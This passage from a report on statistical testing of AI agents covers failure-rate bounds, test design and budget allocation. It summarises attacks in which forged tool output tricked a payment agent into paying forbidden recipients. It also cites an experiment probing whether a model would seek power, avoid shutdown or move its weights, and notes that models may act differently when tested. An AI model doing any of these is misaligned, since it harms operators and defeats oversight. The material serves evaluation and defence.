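The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) uses the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 tasks a day |
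|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 a day |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 9 million | 1 in 3 million | 1 every 300 days |

An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could therefore pass all 300 test runs and still fail up to about 100 times a day. Its failure rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to tell. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, or ten times a day, has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300. A single failure in the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent.

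The 95 per cent is how often the method works, so some bad agents will pass. If 1,000 agents each failed 1 per cent of the time, about 49 would complete 300 runs without a failure.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the agent's real work. If an evaluator writes 300 refund emails for the test, the limit applies only to the kind of email that evaluator writes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that engineers had no way to use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Operating systems, for example, were much more reliable at some sites than at others. Two shops using the same refund agent could likewise see very different failure rates if one sells goods that often break.

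The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs are 60 tasks attempted five times each, and the agent either always fails a given task or never does, the repeats add no information and the limit is 4.9 per cent, the same as for 60 runs.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models. People had written the attacks for a public contest to trick a payment agent. When software checked each payment against a list of permitted recipients, no money went to a forbidden recipient in 69,297 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on the rate of forbidden payments would be 0.0043 per cent. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions, and attacks from the same session can resemble each other. Counting sessions instead gives a limit of 3/790, or 0.38 per cent, nearly 90 times as high. Uchibeke, whose company makes the software, uses the higher figure.

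The grader also has to catch every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean runs doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

Finally, the formula assumes that the agent stays the same. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) points out that if a system's failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment that matters. A refund agent that stores notes about its customers is such a system, and tests of a fresh copy may poorly predict how a copy with six months of notes behaves. The formula also assumes that an agent behaves the same in use as under test, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

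### Combinations of settings

A random sample of real work would eventually include every situation that customers create. An evaluator with 300 runs cannot sample that much work and may prefer to construct the situations deliberately, but there are very many of them.

The refund agent might grow into a general customer-service agent that handles eight types of task and has six tools, each of which may work or fail during a run. Its permissions may allow what the customer wants, require a manager's approval or forbid it. The customer may be clear, vague, angry, dishonest or likely to change their mind. That makes 2<sup>6</sup> × 8 × 3 × 5, or 7,680, possible situations. With 300 runs, an evaluator could try fewer than 4 per cent of them, once each. Getting the failure limit down to 1 per cent in every situation would take about 2.3 million runs per agent, so the whole reference programme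 could test fewer than four such agents a year.

Software testers often reduce the number of cases by covering pairs. They choose cases so that any two settings appear together at least once, without trying every full combination. With three settings of two values each, four cases are enough, compared with eight full combinations:

| Case | Order database | Amount requested | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
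| 1 | Works | Under £100 | Honest |
| 2 | Works | Over £100 | Dishonest |
| 3 | Fails | Under £100 | Dishonest |
| 4 | Fails | Over £100 | Honest |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of their values. The saving is much greater with more settings. For the customer-service agent, 40 cases can cover every pair of values. Task type and customer type have 8 × 5 = 40 pairs, and the evaluator can arrange the other settings so that their pairs appear within the same 40 cases. Running each case seven times would use 280 of the 300 runs.

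The four cases in the table leave out a dishonest customer who asks for more than £100 while the order database is down. This may be the most dangerous combination, because the agent cannot check the customer's story. An agent that overpays only when all three conditions are present would pass every test. Testing every combination of three settings would expose it, but the customer-service agent would need at least 120 cases, leaving about two runs for each. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so we have little reason to expect that testing pairs of settings will reveal every fault.

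Covering pairs also does little to reveal rare events. Seven clean runs of a case are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 per cent in that case. No arrangement of cases will cover a setting that the evaluator never thought of, although a model might help by suggesting more settings.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attacks

A set of cases chosen to cover pairs may include dishonest customers as often as honest ones, while at a real shop honest customers may outnumber dishonest ones by hundreds to one. The share of cases that an agent fails is therefore not an estimate of how often it will fail in use.

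To estimate that rate, an evaluator needs tests drawn from ordinary use, such as a random sample of last month's emails with the names changed. But most runs then go to easy cases. If one email in 500 falsely claims a manager's consent, a sample of 300 has a 55 per cent chance of including none.

In an adversarial test, people or programs look for inputs that make the agent fail. A single success proves that the failure is possible and gives the operator something to fix, but it doesn't show how often customers will cause the failure. In Uchibeke's study, agents without the payment check sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18 per cent. Those 140 runs came from 24 sessions, and one contestant's session produced 67 of them. Without that session, the rate would have been about half as high.

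In most of the successful attacks, the attackers wrote text that looked like output from the tool for verifying recipients, so that the agent seemed to have already approved the payee. This trick worked in 111 of 1,441 runs when Uchibeke replayed the attackers' full series of messages, but in only one of 532 runs with just the final message. A test that used the right attack but only part of the conversation would have missed nearly all of these failures.

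Jones, Tong and colleagues warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a deliberate search for failures can find some that are too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A programme needs both ordinary tasks and deliberate searches, but should report their results separately. If an agent fails 2 of 200 ordinary tasks and 30 of 100 attacks designed to make it fail, the combined figure of 32 in 300 is not its failure rate in use.

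Importance sampling is a way to test difficult cases more often and still estimate a rate. The evaluator deliberately includes too many of them, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

weight = share of such cases in real use ÷ share of such cases in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

In the shop, false claims about the manager make up 1 in 500 emails. The evaluator puts them in half of the 300 runs, so each failure on such an email has a weight of 0.002 ÷ 0.5, or 0.004. If the agent fails 15 of those 150 runs and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 15 × 0.004 ÷ 300, or 1 in 5,000. At 10,000 tasks a day, that is two failures a day. A random sample of 300 emails would very likely have included none of these failures.

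The estimate depends on knowing how common the false claims are. If they make up 1 in 50 emails, there will be 20 failures a day. The evaluator also has to know which kinds of email are risky. The agent passed all 150 ordinary emails, but it could still fail on up to 2 per cent of such emails, or about 200 a day. Importance sampling improved the estimate for one known danger, but it left fewer runs for ordinary emails and so made the estimate for everything else worse.

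### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one another time, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each prompt, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful, so they can compare prompts that have never caused a failure.

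The highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−3</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−2</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10<sup>−1.33</sup>, or 5 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10<sup>−0.89</sup>, or 13 per cent.

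Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods.

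The researchers first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than only the riskiest ten.

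Another of their experiments is closer to autonomy risk. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding being switched off or moving its weights elsewhere. Using samples in which no set of instructions had led the model to favour the bad option, they forecast what share of the full collection would do so. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

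Each set of instructions counts as a different agent under the configuration rule, so an evaluator might test a sample of agents and use this method to estimate how bad the worst of many is. But a model's choice in a questionnaire is much easier to measure than its actions over many steps, and the model may behave differently when it acts. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the sample size, and they assumed that prompts in use would resemble those in the test. They also depend on only ten observations, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate.

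The method would be expensive for agents. Jones and colleagues could often read a probability from the model's calculations in a single step. To estimate one for a whole agent run, an evaluator would have to repeat each task many times. A hundred tasks with 100 runs each would cost about $18,400 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, compared with $550 per agent in the reference programme. A cheaper option would be to save the transcript just before a consequential action and sample only the next step, but this would test only the situations in the saved transcripts.

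### Whether testing can establish very low failure rates

Engineers responsible for aircraft and nuclear plants have long needed evidence of much lower failure rates than these methods can provide. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing could not supply it. Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. The argument has four premises:

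1. Some failures are so harmful that they must be extremely rare.
2. Someone who only watches a system run can learn its failure rate only from its failures, or from their absence.
3. Showing in this way that failures are extremely rare takes an enormous number of runs.
4. Nobody can complete that many runs before the system goes into use.

It follows that testing alone cannot show that such a system is safe enough to use.

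Aircraft need extreme reliability, and a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. Most errors by agents are much less serious. A shop can tolerate an occasional wrong refund of £38, but not an agent that empties its bank account. If the shop handles 10,000 tasks a day and wants to expect no more than one such disaster in ten years, the agent can fail this way in at most 1 in 36.5 million tasks.

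A clean record alone is weak evidence about the future. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for a year without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next year. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to see the system run for a billion hours without failing.

The testing time needed quickly becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. For cars, Kalra and Paddock start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years,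 driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If the cars were in fact 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they were safer.

Less serious failures are common enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the same 100 cars could show that they match the human rate of reported crashes with about a month of crash-free driving. A few thousand runs can provide useful evidence about wrong refunds, but the shop would need about 110 million clean runs to show that emptying the bank account is as rare as it wants. Doing those runs for one agent would take the whole reference programme more than 12 years.

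The limit on time applies less strictly to agents. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. In their example, a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while a system that takes one input a day, each of which can be tested in a tenth of a second, would need 1.32 years. An evaluator can also run hundreds of copies of an agent side by side, so the bigger obstacle is money. At $1.84 a run, 110 million runs would cost about $200 million.

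Repairing faults and retesting does not avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer to find. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Adding a second system to catch the first one's mistakes helps, but it is hard to show by how much. If an agent attempts a dangerous payment once in 1,000 tasks, and a reviewing model misses one in 1,000 of those payments, one gets through in every million tasks. This assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to make a mistake on tasks where the agent has made one. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. The same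 false story may likewise cause both the agent and the reviewer to make a mistake. To confirm the one-in-a-million rate directly, an evaluator would need about 3 million runs in which no dangerous payment gets through.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

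The best reply to the argument disputes its second premise, because evaluators usually have evidence beyond one system's test record. In Littlewood and Strigini's mathematics, earlier evidence can count as extra hours of clean running. If an evaluator had good reason to treat tests of similar agents as equivalent to 2,700 clean runs, another 300 clean runs would bring the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent.

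It is hard to know how much evidence from earlier agents should count towards a new one. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They also considered a development method that had produced *n* successful systems out of *n*. With no other information, the expected chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92 per cent after ten successes. That is encouraging but far from proof of extreme reliability. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically. Agents that share a model and a scaffold may be more alike than the programs Littlewood and Strigini had in mind, but one new tool can create a danger that the earlier agents did not pose.

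Evidence about design is most persuasive when ordinary code limits what the model can do. An engineer can read the rule that blocks payments above £100 and test payments on either side of it, without predicting everything the model might attempt. The payment check in Uchibeke's study is also ordinary code, but a rule about recipients cannot prevent a wrong payment to someone on the permitted list. The check allowed 25,370 payments to permitted recipients during attacks, and the study did not establish whether those payments were legitimate.

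Pooling records from many copies can also provide much more evidence. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks the distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. If the refund agent's copies together handled 10,000 tasks a day for 300 days without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be one in a million. But someone would have to check the payments, and real customers would bear the risk in the meantime. If the operator changed the model, the count would start again. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, with rules that regulators can revise as evidence arrives.

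Pooling results from different agents gives a much weaker guarantee about each agent than about their average. If all 30,000 agents in the reference programme completed their 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on their average failure rate would be about 1 in 3 million. But the average could be that high if one agent failed in 1 per cent of its tasks and the other 29,999 never failed.

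## Dividing a fixed number of runs among many agents

An agent that completes 300 runs without a failure may still fail in up to 1 per cent of its tasks. To find rarer failures without a larger budget, an evaluator has to take runs from some agents and give them to others. The three designs below divide the reference programme's 9 million runs in different ways.

### Three designs

The uniform design gives each of the 30,000 agents 300 runs. The tiered design gives every agent 30 runs, then gives 2,700 more to each of the 3,000 agents the evaluator judges riskiest. The family design sorts the agents into 600 families of 50 similar agents, such as refund agents with the same model and scaffold, and spends 15,000 runs on one representative of each family.

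The pass@*k* formula, applied to failures instead of successes, gives the chance of seeing an agent fail at least once:

| Agents | Runs for each | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all 30,000 | 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| Tiered: 27,000 agents | 30 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Tiered: the 3,000 riskiest | 2,730 | Nearly 100% | 93% | 24% |
| Family: 600 representatives | 15,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 78% |
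| Family: the other 29,400 | 0 | None | None | None |

The three designs use the same number of runs but may not cost the same. The riskiest agents may well use stronger models and work for longer. If their runs cost $10 each instead of the average $1.84, the tiered design would cost about $83 million a year rather than $16.6 million.

### Choosing agents for the deeper tier

Suppose 300 of the 30,000 agents each fail once in 1,000 tasks and the rest never fail. The uniform design would expose about 78 of the 300. If the evaluator filled the deeper tier at random, the tiered design would expose only about 36. It does worse because an agent in the deeper tier gets nine times as many runs as in the uniform design, but its chance of detection rises less than fourfold, while the chance for every other failing agent falls to almost zero.

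To match the uniform design, the evaluator would need to place about a quarter of the faulty agents in the deeper tier, which holds a tenth of all agents. If half of the faulty agents were in that tier, the tiered design would expose about 145 faulty agents in total. The tiered design does worse on more common faults. For agents that fail once in 100 tasks, it would match the uniform design only if 93 per cent of them were in the deeper tier, because 300 runs are enough to expose nearly all such agents.

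The first 30 runs cannot guide this choice. They have only a 26 per cent chance of catching an agent that fails once in 100 tasks, and they would expose about nine of the 300 agents that fail once in 1,000. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence, such as what the agent is authorised to do, an inspection of its code, or tests of its underlying model. The 30 transcripts may still help if they show the agent attempting actions that its permissions blocked.

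An agent's authority can justify testing it more deeply even if authority doesn't predict which agents misbehave. Suppose faulty agents are spread evenly across both tiers, but a failure costs three times as much in the more deeply tested tier because agents there can make larger payments. The tiered and uniform designs would then expose agents responsible for about the same share of the expected loss. If a failure in that tier cost 30 times as much, the tiered design would expose agents responsible for 73 per cent of the expected loss, compared with 26 per cent for the uniform design.

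Operators would have a reason to understate their agents' authority if a deeper test meant delay or a greater chance of failing. The evaluator could check each agent's permissions directly and reserve some deeper tests for agents chosen at random.

### What a representative can show about its family

The family design can find very rare failures, but only in the 600 agents it tests. A clean result for one refund agent gives no direct evidence about the other 49 in its family, one of which may have a higher payment limit or badly written instructions.

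The value of the design depends on how often members of a family share faults. If the 300 faulty agents were scattered at random, about six of the 600 representatives would be faulty, and the programme would find only those six. If faults always affected whole families, all 300 faulty agents would be in six families, and the programme would find them all. Between these extremes, suppose a share *f* of the members of each affected family have the fault. If the evaluator picks representatives at random and checks the whole family whenever one fails, the programme will find about 300 × *f* faulty agents. This is more than the uniform design finds when *f* is above about 26 per cent, not counting the extra runs for those checks.

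There is little direct evidence about how large *f* would be. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measures whether agents' failures coincide when they share a model, and shows that evaluators cannot assume agents working together in one system fail independently. But these agents can pass mistakes to each other, unlike separate members of a family. The earlier evidence on scaffolds suggests that *f* would be higher for faults that come from the model, such as concealing mistakes, than for faults that depend on tools or instructions.

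The family design would also save staff time. If connecting an agent to the harness takes a day, connecting all 30,000 would cost about $24 million, while connecting 600 would cost about $480,000. At $1.84 a run, the difference would pay for nearly 13 million more runs. A comparison that holds only the number of runs fixed therefore understates the advantage of testing fewer agents.

### Stopping a test early

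An evaluator can also save runs by ending each test once the evidence is clear. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories. The evaluator chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running score of how well the results fit each.

Suppose an agent that fails 0.1 per cent of the time is acceptable and one that fails 1 per cent of the time is not. Every run changes the score:

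after a failure: add ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001) = 2.30

after a clean run: add ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) = −0.00905

The evaluator rejects the agent if the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.94, and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94. Otherwise the test continues. These limits keep the chance of wrongly rejecting an agent, and the chance of wrongly accepting one, to about 5 per cent each.

An agent with no failures passes after 326 runs, and one that fails twice in its first 185 runs is rejected. The test would take about 420 runs on average for an agent with the acceptable failure rate and about 250 for one with the unacceptable rate. A fixed-length test with the same limits on wrong decisions would need 628.

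Early stopping saves runs mostly on bad agents. It cannot save many on good ones, because any method needs about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate. An agent that fails 10 per cent of the time will, on average, have its second failure on its 20th run. If 3,000 of the programme's agents were that bad, stopping each one at its second failure would free about 840,000 runs for other agents. But stopping early also ends the search for other faults, so an operator who repairs the fault behind those two failures may discover another one only when the agent is tested again.

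Sequential tests can also show whether an agent has become worse after a change. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that a test of fixed length needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate. In experiments with five models, three kinds of agent and 7,605 runs, Wald's method reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent. That would help a programme whose operators often change their agents, but a new fault that appears once in 1,000 runs is only one-hundredth as large as a ten-point drop, so detecting it would take many more runs.

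Bhardwaj also compared patterns in the transcripts, such as which tools an agent used, rather than only pass-or-fail results. This detected 86 per cent of the changes in behaviour, whereas pass-or-fail results detected none. An evaluator could use such a comparison to choose which agents to retest, but a change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. The results come from a technical report by one independent researcher, so other researchers should check them before a large programme relies on them.

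#### Changing the test as it goes

An evaluator who finds a suspicious result will usually want to investigate it. If the refund agent overpays an angry customer, the next few tasks might involve more angry customers. Ordinary statistical tests do not account for choosing tasks based on earlier results, or for checking the results after every run and stopping when they look bad. An evaluator who keeps checking such a test will eventually reject even a good agent.

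*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with £1 and bets on each run that the agent will do worse than a required standard. If the agent meets the standard on every sufficiently common kind of task, no betting strategy can make money on average. The chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is then at most 5 per cent, whichever tasks the evaluator picks and whenever the test stops. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the agent falls short of the standard. In some experiments, the method reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

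It is much harder to show in this way that an agent is safe. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failure proves that an agent has a weakness, but passing a targeted test shows only that this search didn't find one. A pass would be evidence of general reliability only if the search would eventually have found any weakness that existed. Even then, the guarantee would cover only kinds of task that make up at least a minimum share of use. If the evaluator set that minimum at 1 per cent, the guarantee would not cover the 1 in 500 emails that falsely claim a manager's consent.

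#### Stopping when an estimate is precise

The UK's AI Security Institute has developed optstop, software that ends a test once the estimated score is precise enough, by default to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, ran nine sets of about 2,000 trials in full and then calculated where optstop would have stopped each set. It would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average.

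These were static tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, so the savings may not carry over to agents. The default precision is also too coarse for rare dangerous acts, because an estimate that an agent misbehaves in 0 to 5 per cent of runs could describe an excellent agent or a terrible one.

When the score is close to zero, optstop requires the estimate to be five times as precise, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task even once in 100 attempts may be a concern. In a simulation where the model succeeded in 0.65 per cent of trials, optstop without this safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated a success rate of 2.7 per cent. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8 per cent.

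The safeguard does not apply to scores near 100 per cent, because Pilditch considers rare failures less important when measuring a skill that a model clearly has. But in an autonomy test, the evaluator is looking for rare failures. If the harness scores good behaviour as 1 and bad behaviour as 0, an agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs gets 99.9 per cent, and optstop treats it as an easy case. Scoring the dangerous act as 1 instead would make the safeguard apply.

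### Pooling results from related agents

An evaluator with only 30 runs of one refund agent may have thousands of runs of similar agents. A hierarchical statistical model uses both sets of runs. It treats each agent as a member of a group and moves the estimate for an agent with little data towards the group's average.

Suppose refund agents fail in 1 per cent of runs on average and are similar enough that the family's record is worth 200 runs of evidence about any member. A simple version of the calculation is then:

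estimated failure rate = (failures + 2) ÷ (runs + 200)

An agent with no failures in 30 runs gets an estimated failure rate of 0.9 per cent. Its own results alone are consistent with any rate up to about 10 per cent. An agent with three failures in 30 runs gets an estimate of 2.2 per cent, although it failed 10 per cent of the time.

The low estimate for the second agent could be seriously wrong. A typical member of the family would fail three or more times in 30 runs only about once in 300 tests, so this agent is probably unusual. It may have a tool that the others lack. The evaluator should test it further rather than accept an estimate based largely on other agents that fail less often.

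*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the AI Security Institute for building such models. The software estimates from the data how similar the members of a group are, instead of assuming a figure such as 200 runs. It can combine several levels, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects, and is meant for expensive agent tests that may produce fewer than 20 results each.

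*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignored this grouping gave biased estimates and could make models appear to differ when they didn't. The researchers estimated how much extra reasoning helped on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, estimates from their hierarchical model moved a quarter as much as those from another method that accounted for the groups.

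Grouping also prevents the most heavily tested agents from dominating an average. In tests by Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47 per cent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78 per cent, but the hierarchical model gave an overall score of about 66 per cent, halfway between the two subject scores. In the tiered design, the 3,000 riskiest agents would account for 91 per cent of all runs, so a simple average would mostly reflect their results.

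Pooling is most useful for estimating how a whole family behaves and for deciding where to test next. It gives little protection against a single dangerous agent, because it assumes that an agent with few results probably resembles the others.

### Running fewer tasks

Evaluators have greatly reduced the computing needed for static tests by dropping questions that add little information. Perlitz and colleagues found that a large set of language tests could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank models in nearly the same order, according to the Hugging Face article. Another project cut 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent. Many questions are redundant because only a small part of each set reveals differences between models.

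Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and because results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The proposed method runs new agents only on the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents passed.

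The reasoning comes from item response theory, which people also use to design exams. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the task's pass rate. This is 0.25 when half the agents pass, and 0.0099 when 99 per cent do. A task that nearly every agent passes, or nearly every agent fails, does little to separate strong agents from weak ones.

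Ndzomga repeatedly chose tasks using one group of agents and then predicted the results of agents outside that group. In one version, he held out every agent that used a particular scaffold. He also added agents in the order they had joined a leaderboard, to imitate how an evaluator would use the method over time.

His filter removed between 44 and 70 per cent of the tasks, which makes a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. The Hugging Face article gives a slightly higher range of 2 to 3.5. The shorter tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full tests. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order, averaged 0.94 and was 0.87 at worst. Choosing tasks at random gave a correlation as low as 0.54.

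The shorter tests predicted agents' scores much less well than their rankings. The best selection methods Ndzomga tried explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores when agents with the same scaffold could appear in both groups, but only 65 per cent when the scaffold was new. He therefore recommends publishing only rankings from the shorter tests, and advises against the method where people need to know an agent's absolute ability. The method also needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and it failed on one benchmark that had only four tasks in the right range.

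#### Why a good ranking can miss dangerous acts

A safety certificate depends on whether an agent meets a standard, which a ranking cannot show. The best of 50 refund agents may still empty a bank account once in 1,000 tasks, and all 50 may do so at the same rate.

The filter would also remove the tasks that matter most. If agents misuse the bank account in 1 in 1,000 runs of a task, the pass rate for safe behaviour is 99.9 per cent. The filter drops the task because so few failures barely affect the ranking of agents, but those failures may be the only evidence of the danger.

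Fewer runs also mean a smaller chance of seeing a rare event. If a shorter test cut the runs from 300 to 120, the chance of catching an agent that fails once in 100 tasks would drop from 95 to 70 per cent. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, it would drop from 26 to 11 per cent. A programme could use the filter to measure how well agents do their jobs and spend the saved runs on safety tasks, where it should not use the filter.

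NIST, the US standards agency, draws a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A shorter test that reproduces the ranking on a fixed benchmark may still provide little evidence of how agents would handle the many refund requests that the benchmark leaves out.

### Sharing results

Evaluators often pay for tests that someone else has already run. The Hugging Face article describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to test the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish little more than a final score. The article comes from the team that runs Every Eval Ever, a project that gives evaluators a common format for detailed results and software that converts records from popular testing tools into that format. Dozens of contributors have supplied results.

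They argue that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. For the reference programme, the saving would depend on how many operators submitted identical agents. If every configuration came from two operators, the programme would have 15,000 different agents to test and could give each 600 runs. The chance of catching an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would rise from 26 to 45 per cent.

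Few operators are likely to have identical agents, because each operator's instructions are part of the configuration. Shared results would more often help indirectly, by showing which models have bad tendencies or which tasks tend to provoke them. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a table with a row for each agent and task, listing the result, scaffold, model and date. An autonomy programme would also need to record permissions and standing instructions, so that other evaluators could tell which agents a result applied to.

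If shared transcripts become public, developers can train agents on the test tasks, and agents with web access can look up the answers. Evaluators could keep full transcripts among themselves and publish only summaries. They would also have to check shared results for faults, because one broken grader could mislead everyone who relied on it.

### The case for breadth and the case for depth

Pilditch notes that the cost of testing forces evaluators to choose between covering more ground and measuring each part more thoroughly. One reason to cover more agents is that each configuration can have its own fault. Tests of one shop's agent will not reveal a mistake in another shop's permissions, however many runs they include. A small number of runs is also enough to find serious, common faults. An agent that misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks has a 96 per cent chance of doing so at least once in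 30 runs.

An evaluator who can't tell which agents are dangerous will do better by giving every agent the same number of runs than by giving extra runs to the wrong ones. Equal testing also leaves operators with less to gain from describing their agents as harmless.

The argument for depth is that 300 runs are too few to find the most damaging failures. An agent that empties a bank account once in 1,000 tasks will probably pass, and its operator may then trust it more. If a few thousand agents control most of the money and important systems, strong evidence about them may be worth more than weak evidence about all 30,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard similarly stopped adding models in order to concentrate on measuring reliability.

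Some breadth is worth keeping in any design, because giving every agent 30 runs, as the tiered design does, uses only a tenth of the budget. How to spend the rest depends mainly on how unevenly the possible harm is distributed among agents and how well the evaluator can identify the agents that could cause it. The uniform design is better if the possible harm is not concentrated in a small group of agents and the evaluator has no evidence for focusing on one. The family design is attractive if similar agents usually share faults and connecting each agent to the harness costs much more than running it.

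In its first year, a programme could investigate these questions by choosing 150 families at random, picking two agents from each, and giving each of these 300 agents 3,000 runs. That would take 900,000 runs, a tenth of the budget. The pairs would show how often members of a family share faults, and the evaluator could compare the results with its earlier judgements of risk. However, if only 1 agent in 100 had a serious fault, the sample would contain about three such agents, so the evaluator could answer these questions only for more common faults.

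## Tests written and graded by machines

Even a first-year trial of 900,000 runs would produce more text than people could reasonably read. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the Institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Some transcripts are far longer, with hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, the research group that makes the search tool Docent.

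If a person could review a transcript in 15 minutes, reading all the transcripts from the trial would take 225,000 hours. Reviewing the reference programme's 9 million runs would take 2.25 million hours a year, the work of about 1,350 full-time staff. At $100 an hour, that review would cost $225 million, compared with $16.6 million for the runs.

Writing the tests by hand would take almost as long. If each agent needed 60 tasks of its own and each took an hour to write, 30,000 agents would need 1.8 million hours. Agents could share some tasks, but a test that uses a false claim about a manager's consent has to fit the limits and tools of each shop's agent. Tests also go out of date. Anthropic points out that new models may have been trained on them, or may become too capable for the tests to measure what they were meant to. Models would therefore have to do most of the writing and reading,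 and the evaluator would need to know how often they make mistakes.

### An automated audit, step by step

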